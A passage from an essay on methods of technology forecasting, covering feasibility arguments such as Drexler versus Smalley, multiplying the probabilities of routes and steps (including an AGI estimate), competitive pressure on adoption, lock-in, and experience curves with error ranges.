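Such estimates can be rough if the design leaves room for error. Drexler's later book *Radical Abundance*, as quoted by Farnam Street, says that a scientist must explain a 10% error in a prediction, whereas an engineer can allow for it with a 50% safety margin. The physics must be mature, however. Szabo's *Theoretical Applied Science* (1994) excludes wormholes because the theory behind them is too new, and better long-range weather forecasts because they would need a scientific advance.

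Claims that something is impossible need the same care. Foresight Institute's *Limits and Downsides* points out that people have often confused the limits of their technology with the limits of the possible, and so dismissed heavier-than-air flight and later travel to the Moon. Someone who says a technology is physically impossible should be able to name the law it would violate and calculate the limit.

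Drexler's own forecast, of molecular assemblers, was harder to judge than forecasts of orbital flight. These devices would hold reactive molecules in exact positions so that they bonded only where the designer wanted. The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, thought they were physically impossible. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced an exchange of letters between the two. Smalley argued that pushing two molecules together will cause a reaction, but usually not the right one. He said that proper control would require something like an enzyme, but enzymes need a liquid, and few useful materials can be made in water. Drexler replied that exact positioning prevents most unwanted reactions, and that engineers can change the conditions if they get the wrong product. Smalley expected very few reactions to work reliably.

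*A Matter of Size* (2006), a report by a committee of the US National Research Council, said that Drexler's analysis used accepted science and might belong to the same tradition as Tsiolkovsky's. But it objected that showing a structure would be stable does not show how to build it, and that the tools for building these structures did not exist. The committee concluded that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency that such systems would reach, or which research would lead to them. The objection applies to feasibility arguments in general, because physics can permit a product even if there is no practical way to develop it from today's tools.

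Forty years after Drexler's book, experiments have settled a small part of the dispute. At CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, placed carbon atoms in pairs, one pair at a time, at chosen points on a silicon surface four degrees above absolute zero. Their largest pattern had 18 carbon atoms. Also at CBN, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, found that on bare silicon one molecular tool deposited its carbon in only 107 of 197 attempts. Often it pulled out a silicon atom instead, much as Smalley would have expected. A new tool, with shorter legs and one atom of its core changed, removed silicon in all 163 attempts. Redesigning the tool was Drexler's remedy, and it worked in a vacuum, without the liquid that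 Smalley thought necessary. But the list of reliable reactions is still short, and work on a few atoms on a cold surface is still far from a factory.

Smalley had remarked that scientists who say something is possible are probably underestimating how long it will take, and that those who say it is impossible are probably wrong. Drexler quoted this remark in their 2003 exchange, and so far it fits both of them.

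### What people will pay for

Mining with nuclear explosives was among the worst-rated forecasts on Kahn and Wiener's list, although it was physically possible. The US Atomic Energy Commission's Project Plowshare was meant to dig harbours and canals with such explosives. In July 1962 its Sedan test in Nevada moved about 12 million tons of earth in one explosion and left a crater some 390 metres wide and 100 metres deep. It also sent fallout over several states. Local people and scientists opposed a plan to blast a harbour in Alaska, and a 1963 treaty banned explosions that spread radioactive debris across borders. Plowshare ended in 1977 without digging a harbour or a canal.

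A forecaster has to describe a technology's function as a buyer would, including the price and the side effects. A bomb could dig a large hole cheaply, but the customers also needed the hole to be usable and the people nearby to tolerate the digging.

Forecasters both overestimate and underestimate demand. In *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*, the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko accepts that technology forecasts are generally too optimistic; we do not commute by helicopter, for example. But railways, cars, home computers and wireless telephones all spread more widely than people expected, sometimes surprising even their inventors. Odlyzko calls the human factor the main difficulty, because people may ignore an invention or use it for something its inventors never had in mind.

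AT&T greatly overestimated demand for the Picturephone and underestimated demand for mobile phones. According to a widely repeated account, consultants told the company in the early 1980s that the United States would have about 900,000 mobile phone subscribers in 2000. It had more than 100 million. AT&T knew as much about telephones as anyone, so its errors probably came from misjudging what people wanted and how much prices would fall and handsets would improve.

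A new technology can also increase demand for an older one that forecasters expect it to replace. Passengers and goods needed horses to get to the railway station, and the number of horses in Britain kept growing until 1905, though many people had expected railways to do away with them. Odlyzko thinks people have been making the same mistake for about two centuries when they forecast that better communications will reduce travel.

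Demand matters while a technology is being developed as well as once it is complete. Szabo discusses the "product desert", a gap between today's technology and a feasible future technology, with nothing in between that can be sold. To look for paths across such gaps, Szabo wrote trial business plans, including one for mining gold on Mars, with no intention of raising money. Solar cells had early markets, powering satellites from 1958 and later remote equipment on Earth, decades before they could compete with power stations. For atom-by-atom construction, early customers might be the makers of quantum devices, an application Cowie and colleagues mention, because a small number of exactly placed atoms could be worth a high price to them.

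Neither Odlyzko nor Szabo gives a success rate for demand forecasts. It helps to look at how much money or time people already spend to get something similar, and then at whether they would buy a crude and expensive first version.

### Many routes to one function

Vannevar Bush's 1945 article *As We May Think* described the memex, a desk in which a person would keep books, letters and records, call up any of them on a screen, and link one to another so as to find the connection again. Bush expected the memex to run on microfilm, with a million volumes stored in one end of the desk. Millions of people now do what he described every day, but they use digital computers and a network that fetches documents from machines elsewhere.

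There is a simple reason why function is easier to forecast than implementation. The function arrives if any implementation works, so its probability cannot be lower than that of the likeliest implementation, and is usually higher. If there are k independent routes, each with a probability p of success, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If five independent routes each have a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. The function will therefore probably arrive, even though each route on its own will probably fail. If the routes are equally likely to get there first, each has only about a 13% chance of doing so.

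*Technology Forecasting*, an essay on Gwern's website, argues that pessimists tend to overlook the number of possible routes to a technology. It describes a typical critic who finds a fault in one design and stops looking, although engineers can replace the faulty part or drop the design. Someone who pointed out in 1900 that machines could not flap their wings like birds would have been right, but balloons, propellers, jets and rockets all led to flight. The essay also cites the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, which funded several ways of obtaining the explosive material at the same time.

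The formula assumes that the routes fail independently, but they seldom do. For example, all five methods of making material for the bomb would have failed to produce a weapon if a chain reaction could not spread fast enough to cause an explosion.

Suppose all five routes depend on one shared obstacle, which has a probability c of being overcome. Each route still has a 20% chance overall, so its chance once the obstacle is overcome must be 0.2/c. The chance that at least one route works is then c × [1 − (1 − 0.2/c)⁵].

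| Chance of overcoming the shared obstacle | Each route's chance after that | At least one of 5 routes works | At least one of 20 routes works |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shared obstacle | 20% | 67% | 99% |
| 40% | 50% | 39% | 40% |
| 25% | 80% | 25% | 25% |

If all the routes face the same obstacle, adding more soon stops helping, because the chance that at least one succeeds can't exceed the chance of overcoming that obstacle. Studying the obstacle is then more useful than looking for another route.

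A list of routes also leaves out those that nobody has thought of yet, which makes the estimated chance of success too low. An enthusiast can push the estimate too high by counting variants of one idea separately or by slightly overestimating each route's chance of success. Ten independent routes with a 1% chance each give about a 10% chance that at least one works, but at 5% each they give about 40%, and few people can tell a 1% chance from a 5% one.

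### Many necessary steps

For some goals, every step has to work. Cowie and colleagues built a pattern of eight carbon atoms in four steps, which succeeded 93%, 97%, 92% and 84% of the time over many attempts. Multiplying these rates gives a 70% chance that all four steps succeed. At 93% a step, a run of 100 steps would succeed only about once in 1,400 tries. The National Research Council similarly warned that simple self-assembly, in which molecules join up by themselves, would yield hardly any error-free products if the number of parts was large enough. The odds improve if someone can find and repair a fault before going on. Blue and colleagues did this on a small scale by picking up stray silicon atoms.

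In 2023 Ted Sanders and Ari Allyn-Feuer used the same structure to estimate the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2043. Their definition was demanding, requiring AI to do nearly all valuable work at or below the cost of human labour. They estimated a 60% chance of finding the algorithms, 40% of training them faster than people learn, 16% of running them for under $25 an hour, 60% of building good, cheap robots and 46% of having enough chips and electricity. Each estimate was conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. Multiplying them gives 1.1%. They then multiplied this by the chances of avoiding delays from regulation, AI itself, war, pandemics and economic depression, and arrived at 0.4%.

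The arithmetic is correct, and some of the steps are necessary by definition. For example, an AI that could not do physical work cheaply would not meet their definition, however clever it was. The dispute is over the other steps and the numbers.

Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* uses an election forecast to illustrate how multiplying probabilities often goes wrong. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance of clearing each, and reached about 2%. After Trump had cleared four, that reasoning implied a 25% chance of winning the nomination, but prediction markets gave 74%. A candidate who clears four hurdles is probably stronger than anyone thought, so his estimated chance of clearing the rest should rise. Yudkowsky argues that people find it hard to raise the later probabilities enough when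 they only imagine the early successes. Trump won the nomination, though one surprise cannot show that 2% was the wrong estimate.

The AGI estimate has a similar weakness. Its 30% chance of a delay from war rested largely on the danger to Taiwan, where much of the world's chip production takes place. But an earlier step already assumed a huge expansion of chip production, which might have made Taiwan less critical. When a critic pointed this out, the authors' side replied that the figure might be too high.

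Progress on one step can also make up for slow progress on another. Better algorithms need fewer chips, and cheap chips make wasteful algorithms affordable. Suppose that a technology succeeds if the sum of five independent quantities is above average, and that each quantity is distributed symmetrically around its own average. The chance of success is then 50%. A forecaster who required all five quantities to be above average would put it at 1 in 32, or about 3%.

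Yudkowsky also complains that a chain of steps leaves out alternatives. The AGI estimate listed five kinds of event that could slow progress but gave no separate probability to events that could speed it up. One critic added three such events at 5% each: an international race, an investment boom and early AI that helps with the research. This raised the total from 0.4% to about 14%. At 1% each, the total would have been about 3%. Opinion has since moved further from the original figure. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, many experts began predicting in early 2026 that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, was imminent.

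Dividing a step too finely also lowers the result, because people are reluctant to give any step a probability near 100%. Someone who thinks a step is 90% likely might divide it into five parts and give each part 90%, which multiplies to 59%. To match the original 90%, each part would have to be about 98% likely, which many people would consider overconfident.

Multiplying the probabilities of stages can still be a sound way to forecast. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, a former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters broke questions into stages all the time. A good check is to estimate the whole directly, then divide it into stages in two different ways, and look for the reason if the answers are far apart.

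Most technologies combine the two structures, because they need several functions and each function has several routes. Suppose a machine needs three independent parts, and the one known way of making each has a 50% chance of working. The chance of getting all three is 0.5³, or 12.5%. If each part instead has three independent routes at 50%, the chance of getting that part is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, and the chance of getting all three is 0.875³, or 67%. The forecast therefore depends heavily on whether a step is necessary for the function itself or only for the current design. A step is a bottleneck if every design needs it and it has only one known solution, and the pessimist is right to multiply the probabilities of such steps.

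### Naming the implementation

Looking for bottlenecks also helps with the last of the four questions. *Technology Forecasting* compares two ways of producing human genomes designed for particular traits. In iterated embryo selection, scientists would select the best embryos, turn their cells into eggs and sperm, and repeat the process over many generations in the laboratory. This requires controlling stem cells, and there may be only one effective way to do that. Genome synthesis would build the DNA from scratch, and chemists have many ways of joining its units. Embryo selection had a head start, but the essay considers synthesis more likely to succeed because researchers who get stuck on one method can switch to another.

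That is a reasonable way to rank the candidates, though it ignores demand, and competition may later eliminate designs that work. Some probability should also go to implementations that are not on the list. A careful reader of Bush in 1945 might have given microfilm the highest probability, but should have reserved a good part for "something else".

A forecaster can describe a function loosely to avoid the risk of naming an implementation, but the description can become so loose that the forecast cannot fail. One of Kahn and Wiener's hundred items was "new or improved materials for equipment and appliances", which would come true in almost any year. Wording can also become looser after a forecast is made. Drexler used "nanotechnology" in the 1980s for assemblers and what they would make, but the word came to cover so much other work on small things that by 2003 Drexler had switched to "molecular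 manufacturing". A forecast from 1986 that nanotechnology would become a large industry now looks correct, though nobody has built an assembler.

To guard against this, the forecaster can describe a plausible future in which the forecast would be false, and ask how likely that future is. There is almost no plausible future in which the forecast of improved materials would be false. But "by 2040 somebody will sell a device containing at least a thousand atoms that a machine placed one by one" could easily turn out false, so its outcome would be some evidence about Drexler's idea.

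## Using competitive pressure: when rivalry narrows the possible outcomes

People sometimes adopt a technology they dislike because their rivals already use it. For about 250 years the Tokugawa shoguns, Japan's military rulers, kept most foreigners out and largely did away with firearms. In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived with steamships and heavy guns to demand that Japan open to trade. He said he would come back with more ships. Within 15 years the shogunate had fallen, and the new government was sending people abroad to learn about Western industry.

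In a situation like this, a forecaster may be able to predict that people will adopt a technology without knowing what any of them intend.

### How the pressure works

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now works on AI safety and governance at Google DeepMind, uses Japan as his main example. He set out his theory of "military–economic adaptationism" in 2015 and restated it in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. In his account, every group is at first free to ignore a new capability. Then one group uses it and becomes richer or stronger in war. Its rivals can now adopt the technology too, or go without and gradually lose customers, territory or other resources to the first group. In both cases, the groups that use the technology end up with a larger share of the world's resources.

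The prediction therefore applies to the rivals as a group, and any one of them may refuse. According to the Association for Asian Studies' *World History*, Japan was the only non-Western country that began industrialising and joined the imperial powers in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Many others faced the same military threat and lost land or independence. Someone who argued in 1850 that competition would force China to industrialise by 1900 would have been wrong, even though the industrial countries did come to dominate.

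Rivals often act before they lose anything, because governments and firms can imagine a defeat and adopt a technology to avoid it. Dafoe compares this to engineers testing a wing in a wind tunnel instead of building the aircraft and seeing whether it crashes. A rival's fear of defeat can be mistaken. The United States built the atomic bomb partly because it feared a German programme that hardly existed.

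Such an argument can predict the outcome of a rivalry more reliably than its date. Suppose the users of a technology start with 1% of all resources, and their resources grow faster than everyone else's by a rate g each year. If nobody copies them, they will hold half of all resources after ln(99)/g years. That is 23 years if g is 20%, 92 years if it is 5%, and 460 years if it is 1%. The users win in all three cases, so a forecaster can be badly wrong about g and still predict the outcome correctly, but not the date. If g is only 1%, even the outcome is doubtful, because a better technology will probably come along within 460 years.

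Dafoe's argument depends on the strength of the competition as well as the size of the advantage. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe, pointed out that Japan could do without modern weapons for so long because it was an island and hard to invade. A state on the open plains of Asia would have had far less choice. Dafoe accepts that military competition has weakened in modern times but thinks it still matters. Economic competition can have the same effect without a threat of war. Britain, for example, kept small, locally controlled power stations, which the historian Thomas Hughes thought suited its politics, until they became too expensive and it adopted a national grid.

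The last condition is scale. The argument works best for large groups over long periods, and is little help in predicting what one workshop or ministry will do next year.

Dafoe chose Japan because the outside pressure there was unusually easy to see. In most cases it is mixed with other motives, since people also copy powerful countries for status. We cannot infer from one case chosen for its clarity how often competition has this effect or how strong the effect is.

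### Two centuries of adoption

Milner and Solstad (2021), in *Technological Change and the International System*, provide the best available test of whether countries adopt technology faster when power is spread more evenly among them. The study covers twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. Milner and Solstad reasoned that governments often protect established industries from new technology, but that doing so is riskier when they might have to face a rival of similar strength.

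They measured adoption as the yearly change in the logarithm of the number of units per person, such as telephones or kilometres of railway. To measure how concentrated power was, they used an index based on each state's share of the world's population, city population, military spending, soldiers, iron and steel production, and energy use. If πᵢ is the average share of state i and there are n states, the index is

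√[(Σπᵢ² − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)].

It is 0 if all states are equal and 1 if one state has everything. Over the two centuries it ranged from 0.22 to 0.42.

Milner and Solstad found that when the index was one standard deviation (0.04) below its average, adoption grew by 5.6% a year instead of 4.26%. Units per person double in about 12 years at the faster rate and about 16 at the slower one. The effect was about 20% larger when they left out televisions and cash machines, which are of little use against a foreign threat, as one would expect if governments were worried about their rivals.

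They also ran Granger tests, which check whether past values of one series help predict another after accounting for the second series' own past. Changes in the concentration of power helped predict later changes in adoption, but not the other way round.

This is good evidence that the two are related, but it is weaker evidence of causation than the 82,567 observations in the main analysis suggest, because the index has only one value a year for the whole world. The test therefore rests on 188 years of a single history, in which many other things were changing. When Milner and Solstad added the world's average level of democracy to their yearly analysis, the estimated effect of concentration fell by about a third. The index also includes steel and energy, which themselves depend on technology, but the result held when they removed both.

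Sweden's railways are an example of this pressure in practice. The Swedish parliament had debated and rejected state funding for railways for more than 25 years. Landowners feared the political effects of industry, and some opponents argued that trains would spread cholera. The Crimean War broke out in October 1853, and soon afterwards parliament agreed to large public investments. Johan August Gripenstedt, later the finance minister, compared railways to fortifications. By the early 1870s, almost 15% of government revenue went into building railways.

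The speeches are good evidence of what moved the politicians but weaker support for the statistics, because the index fell by only a third of a standard deviation between 1845 and 1853. By Milner and Solstad's estimate, a fall of that size would speed up adoption by less than half a percentage point a year. A war between the great powers probably mattered more than the gradual shift that the index measures.

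For a forecaster, the study's main limit is that it concerns diffusion. It does not address why some technologies spread faster than others or why some countries adopt them sooner, and it found no link between the concentration of power and how quickly people invented the twenty technologies. Rivalry between states may speed the spread of railways through a country without bringing forward the invention of the locomotive.

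### The bicycle seen from close up

Many historians and sociologists of technology would object that nothing about a design looks inevitable while people are still arguing about it. In *The social construction of facts and artefacts*, Pinch and Bijker laid the foundations of this view, known as social constructivism. They used "interpretative flexibility" to mean that different groups can see the same object as different things, and "closure" to mean the end of the argument between them.

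The constructivists' best-known example is the bicycle. In the 1870s the usual machine had a huge front wheel with the rider perched on top. *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* lists makers, athletic young riders, women cyclists and people who hated cycling among the groups that saw it differently. The young men thought it fast and daring, while many others thought it dangerous. According to Rosen, in *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes*, it took nineteen years to settle on the "safety" bicycle, with low wheels, a chain to the rear wheel, a diamond-shaped frame and air-filled tyres. In the constructivist account summarised in *The Social Construction of Technology*, designers stop when the groups that matter accept that the design works for them, whether or not it works in some objective sense.

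Dafoe replies that the two sides study different scales. Scholars who study daily decisions, Dafoe observes, tend to conclude that people were free to choose, while those who study centuries tend to conclude that they were not. Wars, for instance, are rare in one person's working life but common over several centuries. Similarly, scientists who correctly explain ripples on the sea by wind or thrown stones might wrongly dismiss a colleague's claim that the Moon makes the water rise and fall, because they see no sign of the Moon's effect up close.

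The reply is sound, but it doesn't help a forecaster much with medium-sized developments, such as the shape of a bicycle over twenty years. For these it is better to look for a contest with a clear result. Racing provided one in British cycling, because it quickly settled which machine won, while arguments about which was more dignified could go on for years. The first national championships for safety bicycles took place in 1889, and a year later R. J. Mecredy won all of them on the new air tyres. The high-wheeler championships of 1892 had hardly any entrants, and the organisers then dropped them.

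Even so, a forecaster in 1875 who reasoned from competition could at best have predicted that a faster machine would displace a slower one, not that it would have a diamond-shaped frame. The constructivists' evidence is a good reason to use this kind of reasoning only to forecast what a technology will do, not how it will be built.

### When one design must win but nobody can say which

Competition can also guarantee that a single design will dominate without determining which one. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (W. Brian Arthur, 1983) explains how this happens when a technology improves as more people use it, for example because engineers learn from experience and users can find spare parts and trained staff more easily.

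In Arthur's model, two designs, A and B, compete for two equally common types of buyer, who arrive in random order. Suppose one type prefers A by 9.5 points, the other prefers B by the same amount, and each sale makes the design sold one point more valuable to later buyers. At first, everyone buys their favourite, so A's lead is equally likely to rise or fall by one with each sale. But once A is ten sales ahead, its extra ten points outweigh the 9.5-point preference for B, so every later buyer chooses A and its lead keeps growing. The same happens to B if it gets ten sales ahead.

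A random walk between two such barriers is certain to hit one of them in the end. Here it takes 100 sales on average, and each design has an even chance. More generally, if A needs a lead of U sales to win over B's natural buyers, and B needs a lead of L to win over A's, then A wins with probability

L / (L + U).

If A's natural buyers preferred it by 19.5 points instead of 9.5, B would need to be 20 ahead to win them over, and A's chance would rise to 20/30, or 67%. The forecaster in this example knows everybody's tastes and exactly how fast both designs improve, but not the order in which the buyers will arrive, and so still has one chance in three of naming the wrong winner.

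Anyone can try a similar process with an urn, which is easy to simulate on a computer. Start with one red ball and one blue, each standing for a unit of a rival design. Each new buyer adds a ball, and the rule for choosing its colour represents the strength of the feedback. These are the long-run results, which can be calculated exactly:

| How the next buyer chooses | Long-run market | Chance that one design ends with over 90% |
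|---|---|---|
| By tossing a coin | Half each | 0% |
| With chances in proportion to the number of balls of each colour | Any split is equally likely | 20% |
| With chances in proportion to the square of that number | One design takes practically everything | 100% |

Under the third rule, the feedback is so strong that in 54% of runs the losing colour never gains a ball after the start. Each design has a 50% chance of winning before the first sale. The leader's chance rises to 88% after one sale, and to 98% if it also makes the second. A forecaster who suspects strong feedback should therefore predict early that there will be one winner, but wait for the first sales before naming it. Arthur's model leaves out tactics that firms can use in real markets, such as cutting prices to gain an early lead.

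A worse design can win. Suppose all buyers are alike, A is worth 10 points plus 1 for every earlier sale of A, and B is worth 8 points plus 3 for every earlier sale of B. The first buyer picks A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and every later buyer picks A too. The eleventh buyer gets 20 points from A, but would have got 38 from B if everybody had chosen B from the beginning. This is called lock-in, where an early lead makes a design hard to displace even if it is not the best. The outcome here is easy to predict, but a forecaster who assumed that competition selects the best design would get it wrong.

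Arthur's most familiar example is the QWERTY keyboard. In 1873 Christopher Sholes arranged the letters so that the bars of his typewriter would jam less often. Employers bought the machines, typists learned the layout and other makers copied it, and the layout stayed in use after the bars that jammed were gone. Arthur repeated a report that the rival Dvorak layout was 35% faster, a claim other economists later disputed. He also suggested that steam cars might have matched petrol cars if they had been developed as much, and that petrol gained its decisive lead between 1896 and 1898 because one or two models were temporarily better.

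Dafoe suspects that people overstate the case for such accidents, because some paths were much more workable than others. The steam example is open to that doubt, since nobody knows what another century of work on steam cars would have produced. The mathematics shows that lock-in to a worse design can happen, but not how often it does. Accidental lock-in is most plausible where the options hardly differ, as with which side of the road people drive on. Similarly, some early clocks had hands that turned anticlockwise, a convention that died out after about 1550.

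Many technologies lack this kind of feedback. Hydroelectric power gets more expensive as builders use up the good sites, so it tends to share the market with other sources. Two kinds of cotton-spinning machine coexisted into the 1920s because one was more efficient and the other could handle more grades of cotton. In such cases, market shares are fairly predictable in Arthur's model, and there may be no single winner.

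### Useful technologies that people gave up

If competition forces people to adopt useful technologies, they should rarely have refused one. Matthijs Maas, who researches AI governance, reports about 160 possible cases of refusal, though many still need proper study. His *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes some of them, including weapons that spread radioactive dust and a planned Soviet computer network.

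Some technologies that were never adopted fall outside the conditions of Dafoe's argument because they offered only a small advantage. The physicist Edward Teller proposed a bomb of 10,000 megatons, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. No government built it. Ordinary hydrogen bombs could already destroy any city, so a rival would have gained little by building Teller's. Nuclear-powered aircraft were costly and risky, and missiles could do much the same job.

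In other cases, the benefits would not have gone mainly to whoever used the technology. AI Impacts' *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* estimates that geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, could bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year at a cost of $1–10 billion, a ratio of at least a hundred to one. Yet the countries with most to gain have not pursued it, and opposition from scientists and activists has held back the research. A cooler climate would help a country's rivals as well as the country itself, so no country falls behind by leaving the work to others. Competition therefore creates little pressure to act, however large the benefits are.

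The Soviet network is different because rivalry with the United States was intense and the benefits could have been large, yet a committee still stopped it. Dafoe's theory allows a group to refuse a technology and fall behind, so this case does not refute it, but a forecast that the Soviet Union in particular was bound to build an internet would have been wrong.

Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for the competitive argument. Only nine states have them today, and by Maas's count, governments gave up most of the 31 to 38 programmes that they had started or considered. From the 1950s a dozen countries, including Sweden, Canada and Australia, seriously considered or pursued the bomb, and a forecaster applying the competitive argument would have expected most of them to get it. The bomb offered an enormous advantage, the Cold War was at its height and the means to build one were spreading.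 Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* reports that Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, observed in 1960 that every country able to make an atomic bomb had done so.

We can explain this within the theory. Canada and Australia could rely on American protection, which weakened the pressure on them, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 gave governments some assurance that their neighbours were holding back too. But these explanations came after the forecast had failed. If we can always find a missing condition after a failure, no outcome can prove the theory wrong, and it is no use for forecasting. Healey's observation also rested on only a handful of countries, and the first few to build a weapon are likely to be the ones that want it most.

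Competition made it very likely that some states would have the bomb, but the chance of every capable state having it was much lower than Healey's remark suggested. Alliances, treaties and inspections can change how much rivals have to fear from one another, so a forecaster has to predict those as well.

Maas argues that we underestimate restraint because a weapon that nobody built leaves little trace. People also tend to assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked. The warning is reasonable, but a list of cases cannot show how often restraint happens, because nobody has counted the tempting technologies that people did adopt. Some projects also ended because of cost, political instability or quarrels between departments rather than a deliberate choice, and a forecaster cannot count on such problems to stop every rival at once.

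### Checking an argument from competition

Somebody who says "they will have to adopt it, because their rivals will" should be able to answer these questions:

1. What will the technology let its users do, described without naming a particular design?
2. Who are the rivals, and what will those who refuse lose, and how soon?
3. How much better is it than the best alternative, including what the rivals already have?
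4. Does the user gain at the expense of others, or does everybody share the benefit?
5. Could the rivals agree to hold back and check that the others are doing so, or could some of them shelter behind an ally?
6. Does each design improve as more people use it? If so, there may be a single winner, and it may not be the best design.
7. What would show that the forecast was wrong? As with any forecast, it is best to write the answers down beforehand.

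Good answers support a high probability that someone will adopt the function and that those who do will gain ground. They are much less useful for predicting when this will happen. An observer in 1650 could have reasoned correctly that Japan would eventually need modern weapons, but the prediction would have taken two centuries to come true. Good answers give hardly any help in predicting who the adopter will be, because the argument treats rivals as interchangeable and assumes that if one refuses, another will take its place.

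## Using aggregate trends: why sums of many efforts are easier to forecast

An argument from competition can show which way a technology will move but not how fast, so forecasters usually estimate the speed from measured trends. In a passage of *The Year 2000* that Muehlhauser reproduces, Kahn and Wiener wrote that anything that depends on "large, aggregative phenomena" is often better suited to long-range planning than anything that depends on unique circumstances or a special sequence of events. For example, a city can usefully project the demand for recreation much further ahead than a government can foresee its problems with other countries.

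### Why deviations cancel

Suppose 100 firms are trying to make the same product more cheaply. They cut their costs by an average of 10% in a year, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, so a forecast for any one firm is nearly worthless. But if the firms' deviations are independent, the good results partly offset the bad ones, and the average over all 100 firms has a standard deviation of only 30/√100, or 3 percentage points.

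Firms also have problems in common. If s is the standard deviation for one firm, n the number of firms and ρ the correlation between any two of them, the variance of the average is

s² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

With a correlation of 0.2 between firms, the standard deviation of the average over 100 firms is 13.7 points instead of 3. Even a million firms would only bring it down to 13.4, because adding firms averages out their independent variation but not the variation they share.

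Solar panels show both effects. Their price depends on thinner silicon wafers, more efficient cells, cheaper glass and many other improvements, and if one of these is late another may be early. But many makers also need silver, so a jump in its price affects them all at once and doesn't average out. According to PV Tech's *ITRPV 2026* (2026), silver reached a record $3,729 a kilogram in January 2026. The leading type of cell uses about 10 milligrams per watt, so at that price the silver alone cost 3.7 cents per watt. Finished panels had sold for about 9 cents per watt a few weeks earlier, according to the International Technology Roadmap for Photovoltaics, or ITRPV (2026), a yearly report by 38 companies and institutes in the industry.

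Peter Turchin, who applies mathematical models to history, points out that the number of people who will die by suicide in the United States in 2026 is predictable within a small margin, although it is hard to predict which individuals will. He uses the same reasoning against the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that nobody can predict history because nobody can predict future discoveries. Computer chips improved at a fairly regular rate for decades, although no one could have described all the necessary inventions in advance. A forecaster can therefore sometimes predict how much progress a field will make without knowing what it will discover.

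### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore, who later ran the chip maker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Researchers now use "Moore's law" more broadly, to mean that the cost of a technology changes exponentially with time:

p(t) = p(0) × e^(μt),

where p(t) is the cost after t years and μ is the drift, the average yearly change in the cost's natural logarithm. If μ is −0.10, the cost falls by about 9.5% a year.

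Theodore Wright proposed a different rule in 1936, from work on aircraft. In Wright's law, cost depends on how many units people have ever made:

p = B × x^(−w),

where x is cumulative output, B is a constant and w measures how strongly cost responds to experience. Each doubling of x cuts the cost by the same share, 1 − 2^(−w), known as the learning rate. If w is 0.32, the learning rate is 20%, whether output goes from 100 units to 200 or from one million to two million.

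The two laws suggest different policies. If experience itself makes a product cheaper, a government can speed up progress by buying more of it. If cost falls with time whatever anyone does, the government would do better to wait for the lower price.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested Wright's law, Moore's law and four alternatives on 62 technologies, mostly chemicals, computer hardware and energy. They used hindcasting, which means fitting a formula only to the data available at some past date and comparing its forecasts with what happened next. Wright's law did best and Moore's was close behind, though the gap widened slightly at long horizons. A formula based only on yearly output did worse at short horizons. One that combined time with cumulative output fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it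 from the comparison. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws.

Devendra Sahal had already explained why the two laws might perform alike. If cumulative output grows exponentially at a rate g, Wright's law gives a cost that falls exponentially at a rate w × g, which is Moore's law. Nagy and colleagues found that output did grow roughly exponentially in almost every case, so the near tie between the laws is weak evidence about which one describes the cause. Agreement between them is also weak confirmation of a forecast, because they tend to be wrong together. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that in the vast majority of cases their errors had the same sign and a similar size.

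Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts when output stops growing exponentially, as may be happening with solar modules. ITRPV puts shipments at 703 gigawatts in 2024 and 706 in 2025, and cumulative shipments at 3,178 gigawatts by the end of 2025. If shipments stay at 706 gigawatts a year, the cumulative total will double in 4.5 years and double again 9 years later. At the historical learning rate of 26%, Wright's law gives a price 45% lower after those 13.5 years, while Moore's law with a drift of −0.10 gives one 74% lower. A forecaster who uses Wright's law also has to forecast output, which can be the harder task.

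### Putting an error range on a trend

A trend line gives a single number for each future year, which is of limited use without an estimate of its likely error. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) calculates the likely size of that error and checks it against past data. The study started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount.

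They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t).

Here y(t) is the natural logarithm of the cost in year t, μ is the drift, and n(t) is a random shock with an average of zero and a standard deviation of K, the volatility. The shocks accumulate, so if a shortage makes a product 30% more expensive this year, the model predicts that next year's price will fall from the new level, whereas a trend line predicts a return to the old path. Farmer and Lafond found the random walk more accurate on average than the trend line, especially over short periods.

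To forecast τ years ahead, they added τ times the estimated drift to the latest logarithm. Two things can make such a forecast wrong. One is future shocks. There will be τ of them, each with variance K², so if they are independent they contribute K²τ. The other is a wrong estimate of the drift. An average over m past yearly changes has a variance of K²/m, and the forecast multiplies any mistake in it by τ, which contributes K²τ²/m. The variance of the total error is the sum of the two:

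K² × (τ + τ²/m).

At short horizons the future shocks matter most. Once the horizon exceeds the number of past changes, the uncertain drift matters more.

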